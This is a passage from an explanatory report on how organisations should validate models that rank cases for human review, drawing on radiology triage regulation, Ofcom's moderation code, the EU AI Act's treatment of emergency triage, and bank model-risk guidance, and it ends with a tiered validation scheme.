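### When a case ranked low still gets its turn

The best reason to test an estimator less is that it may only put cases in order. US rules for radiology triage software, which scans medical images and alerts clinicians to the ones that look urgent, are designed around that situation. The regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080, defines the software as a device that "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the usual reading process remains the default for every image.

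One such product flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. *From X-Rays to AI* reports a test on 619 X-rays, 139 of which showed a collapsed lung. The product flagged 94.2% of those and correctly left 90.8% of the others unflagged, which means it missed 8 cases and raised 44 false alarms.

Suppose a hospital uses software this accurate on 10,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. The software will flag about 94 of the 100, miss 6 and raise about 910 false alarms. A radiologist still reads the 6 missed X-rays because they stay in the ordinary queue. They wait slightly longer, since flagged X-rays go first. In a queue of 100 X-rays with 10 flagged, the average unflagged X-ray waits while five extra ones are read.

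If the hospital instead sent every unflagged image down the fast path, the software would be just as accurate and radiologists would have about 9,000 fewer images to read, but nobody would look at the six collapsed lungs. Nobody would look for tumours or pneumonia in the other images either, and the software checks for only one condition.

Even with the safer design, the regulation requires the maker to show that the software provides effective triage, for example by shortening the time until a clinician reviews the urgent images. The test needs enough cases from important groups of patients to measure performance in each, and the maker must also report how accurate the software is on its own. Software that helps doctors detect and diagnose disease is in the same regulatory class, but its makers must show that it improves doctors' accuracy.

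### Queues that don't reach everyone

A ranked queue merely delays low-ranked cases as long as reviewers eventually reach them. But if 1,200 posts join a queue every day and reviewers can read only 1,000, always taking the highest-ranked first, about 200 posts a day will never be read. The ranking then acts as a cut-off for the fast path, even though nobody set one.

Rules that close old cases have the same effect. Meta's system closed the reports about the Iraqi photo after 48 hours without a review, and posts dropped out of its fact-checking queue after seven days. A post with a low forecast may never reach a person, even in a system that a product manager may describe as "only prioritising".

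It's therefore better to measure what happens to cases than to rely on the design documents. The organisation can record what share of cases leave the queue unread and how long the slowest cases wait. If 15% leave unread, the estimator determines which cases get human review.

#### Ofcom's measure on prioritisation

Ofcom's code for social media services includes a measure on the order of review, for services that are large or at risk of several kinds of illegal harm. A platform should have a policy that takes account of at least three factors:

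- the desirability of "minimising the number of United Kingdom users encountering" an illegal item
- how severe the potential harm is
- how likely the content is to be illegal, including whether a trusted flagger reported it

These are close to Meta's reach, severity and likelihood. The code doesn't mention virality by name, but a platform needs some idea of how far a post will spread to minimise the number of people who see it. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), published in June as a draft not yet in force, has the same wording for this measure as the December 2024 version. Ofcom doesn't ask platforms to test the forecast in either version.

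Other parts of the code might reveal a bad forecast indirectly. The same services should set targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation and measure their performance against them. A suspect post that waits for weeks would count against the speed target, but a post that the primary model confidently rates as lawful may never come under suspicion, so its delay may never be counted. Large services at risk of several harms should also have an independent team check that their safety measures work. That team could examine the forecasts, though the code doesn't require it to.

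Ofcom asks for much more testing of hash matching, which detects known child abuse images by comparing uploads with a database. It says platforms should review the technology's performance at least every six months, have people check an appropriate proportion of the matches and keep statistics on the errors. Ofcom probably asks for more here because a match leads directly to removal and sometimes to a report to the police. But the human checks cover only images that the software matched, and none of the measures requires anyone to check a random sample of what it let through, which is the main test a stakes estimator needs.

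### When the delay is the harm

The EU's AI Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk, even though almost every patient eventually sees a clinician. Annex III of the Act lists systems that evaluate emergency calls, set priorities for sending out emergency services or triage emergency patients. Providers of high-risk systems have extra legal duties meant to ensure that the systems are accurate and safe and don't discriminate.

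A provider can claim an exemption if its system does only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment, among other grounds. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret these grounds strictly. Sorting school applications by grade level is a narrow procedural task, but scoring or ranking them probably isn't. A system that evaluates an individual case isn't merely preparatory.

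A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption, and profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's health or behaviour. A score that forecasts whether a patient will deteriorate seems to count as profiling, so a hospital's stakes estimator would probably not qualify even if it only sorted the queue.

The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* suggest that software can be high-risk even if it only orders a queue. One system listens to emergency calls that nobody has answered yet and alerts the human call-taker to any that sound life-threatening. It is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do. Software that ranks emergency patients without making a clinical assessment is also high-risk.

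The exempt systems don't judge individual emergencies. One interprets data on wildfire or flood risk so commanders can decide where to place fire engines in advance. Another shows first responders the locations and body temperatures of casualties, without ranking them.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider also couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission would treat several linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Human involvement doesn't remove the high-risk label. A hospital that used one model to diagnose patients and another to choose which diagnoses a doctor checks would have to meet the same duties for both. These details may change before the guidelines are final.

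An amending law passed in 2026 also delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Triage software that legally counts as a medical device may fall under the later date. Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so providers don't yet have an official standard for how accurate a triage system has to be.

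Most of the other estimators covered so far seem to fall outside the list. Annex III includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and it doesn't list content moderation as an area (European Union, 2024). A bank's forecast of fraud losses and a platform's forecast of views can therefore keep a case away from human reviewers without triggering the high-risk duties.

### Overestimates, expense and plain rules

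#### Whether overestimates are harmless

If overestimates only take up reviewers' time, a team can concentrate on testing for underestimates. This requires that the organisation can add reviewers as needed. Otherwise, an unnecessary review may prevent another case from being reviewed.

Review can also hurt the person whose case is reviewed. The European Commission classes software that flags benefit applications for a fraud investigator as high-risk, even though the investigator makes the decision, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. A bank's fraud check can similarly hold up a customer's house deposit. Validation in these cases has to cover both overestimates and underestimates of the stakes.

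#### Whether testing costs too much

The earlier bank audit covered 5,950 payments out of a million and would cost £89,250 at £15 per payment. Its estimate was that 1,200 frauds had taken the fast path. Victims of authorised push payment scams lost an average of about £1,110 per payment in 2025, so a correction that stopped 27 of the 1,200 frauds would save about £30,000 per million payments.

| Bank | Payments per day | Time for the audit to pay for itself |
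|---|---|---|
| Large | 100,000 | about a month |
| Small | 1,000 | about eight years |

The number of audits needed depends mainly on how rare the misses are, so a small organisation needs about as many as a large one but has far fewer cases to benefit from them. Cost is therefore a good reason for the small bank to limit validation, but a poor one for the large bank.

A small bank could buy a tested estimator from a vendor. The Federal Reserve advises banks to validate and monitor bought models too, because a model that worked for the vendor's other clients may not suit the bank's own customers. The bank could also avoid an expensive test by using the estimate only to add to the reviews it already does.

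#### Whether a plain rule would do as well

Sorting payments by amount or posts by recent views takes no training and is easy to explain. In the YouTube simulation, the new index's advantage over existing rules was as small as 3.6%. For many platforms, an advantage that small may not justify a forecasting model and the staff to maintain it.

A simple rule can still be badly wrong, as the Emergency Severity Index and the £200 transfer showed. But anyone can read the rule to see what kinds of cases it will miss, and it changes only when somebody edits it, so it doesn't need the retesting that a model needs after each retraining. The organisation still has to find out how many serious cases the rule misses.

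A simple rule is also the best benchmark for a forecasting model, though comparing the two takes a lot of data. Suppose the forecasting model would catch 100 of the primary model's 200 serious errors and the rule would catch 90. If an audit finds 20 of the 200 errors, the forecasting model will have caught about ten of them and the rule about nine. That difference is much too small to show that the forecasting model is better.

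### Matching the effort to the consequences

The supervisors' guidance calls for more rigorous oversight of more material models. A bank judges each model's materiality from its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the model's output affects business decisions, and may simply identify and monitor the immaterial ones. The Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued the guidance on 17 April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

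On that basis, a large bank's stakes estimator could be as material as its fraud model, since both affect whether the same payments get reviewed. But the guidance isn't binding, and the Federal Reserve says a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for not following it.

The guidance also doesn't cover estimators that use simple arithmetic, rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, or generative AI. It would exclude a rule that sends every payment under £100 down the fast path and a language model that rates the stakes of each payment. Either could let as many frauds skip review as a statistical model that the guidance covers. The agencies leave the controls for such tools to each bank's risk management.

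A materiality rating is itself a forecast of stakes, so it needs validation too. Checking every forecast with another forecast would never end. In practice the problem is manageable because a bank has perhaps a few hundred models, rather than millions of payments, so people can rate each model by hand and review the ratings every year.

The following scheme sorts estimators by the consequence of ranking a case too low.

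| How the organisation uses the estimate | What happens to a case ranked too low | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| To choose which cases take the fast path | No person sees it | Full |
| To order a queue that reviewers don't finish, or that drops old cases | Often, no person sees it | Full |
| To order a queue where everyone gets seen but delay does lasting harm, as in emergency triage | A person sees it too late | Full, including time to treatment |
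| To order a queue with an enforced maximum wait that is short enough to prevent most of the harm | A person sees it slightly later | Monitoring |
| To add cases to an existing review process, with extra reviewers to handle them | It gets the same treatment as before | Monitoring |

**Full validation** should be as thorough as the testing of the primary model. It includes the five-step test described earlier, with separate results for each important language or patient group and a measure of how many of the primary model's errors the estimator catches. Someone other than the developers should review the results and have the authority to stop the launch. If several primary models share the estimator, it should meet the strictest row that applies to any of them.

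The two models don't need the same accuracy, because an underestimate makes a case miss review only if it is at least as large as the case's shortfall factor. The pass mark should therefore limit how many serious cases miss review. The average size of the error matters much less.

Monitoring takes much less work. The organisation records how long cases wait, how many leave the queue unread, and how often reviewers change the decisions the estimator sent them. It also occasionally compares the estimator with a simple rule. Some regulators ask for more than this for radiology software, even when the ordinary queue stays in place, and a hospital would have to meet those rules whatever its own scheme allowed.

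An organisation that needs full validation but lacks the resources for it can change how it uses the estimator. It can keep the old review process running alongside the estimator, guarantee a maximum wait, or use fixed cautious values of s for the kinds of case it hasn't tested.

An estimator that needed only monitoring can come to need full validation even if nobody changes it. Suppose reviewers read all 1,000 posts in a daily queue, and then the platform cuts a fifth of the reviewers. The rest read only 800 posts a day, so the estimator's ranking now decides which 200 nobody sees. Managers may think of the cut as a staffing decision and never tell the team responsible for the model. That team should therefore base its alert on the queue, for example by starting full validation whenever more than 1% of a week's cases leave the queue unread.
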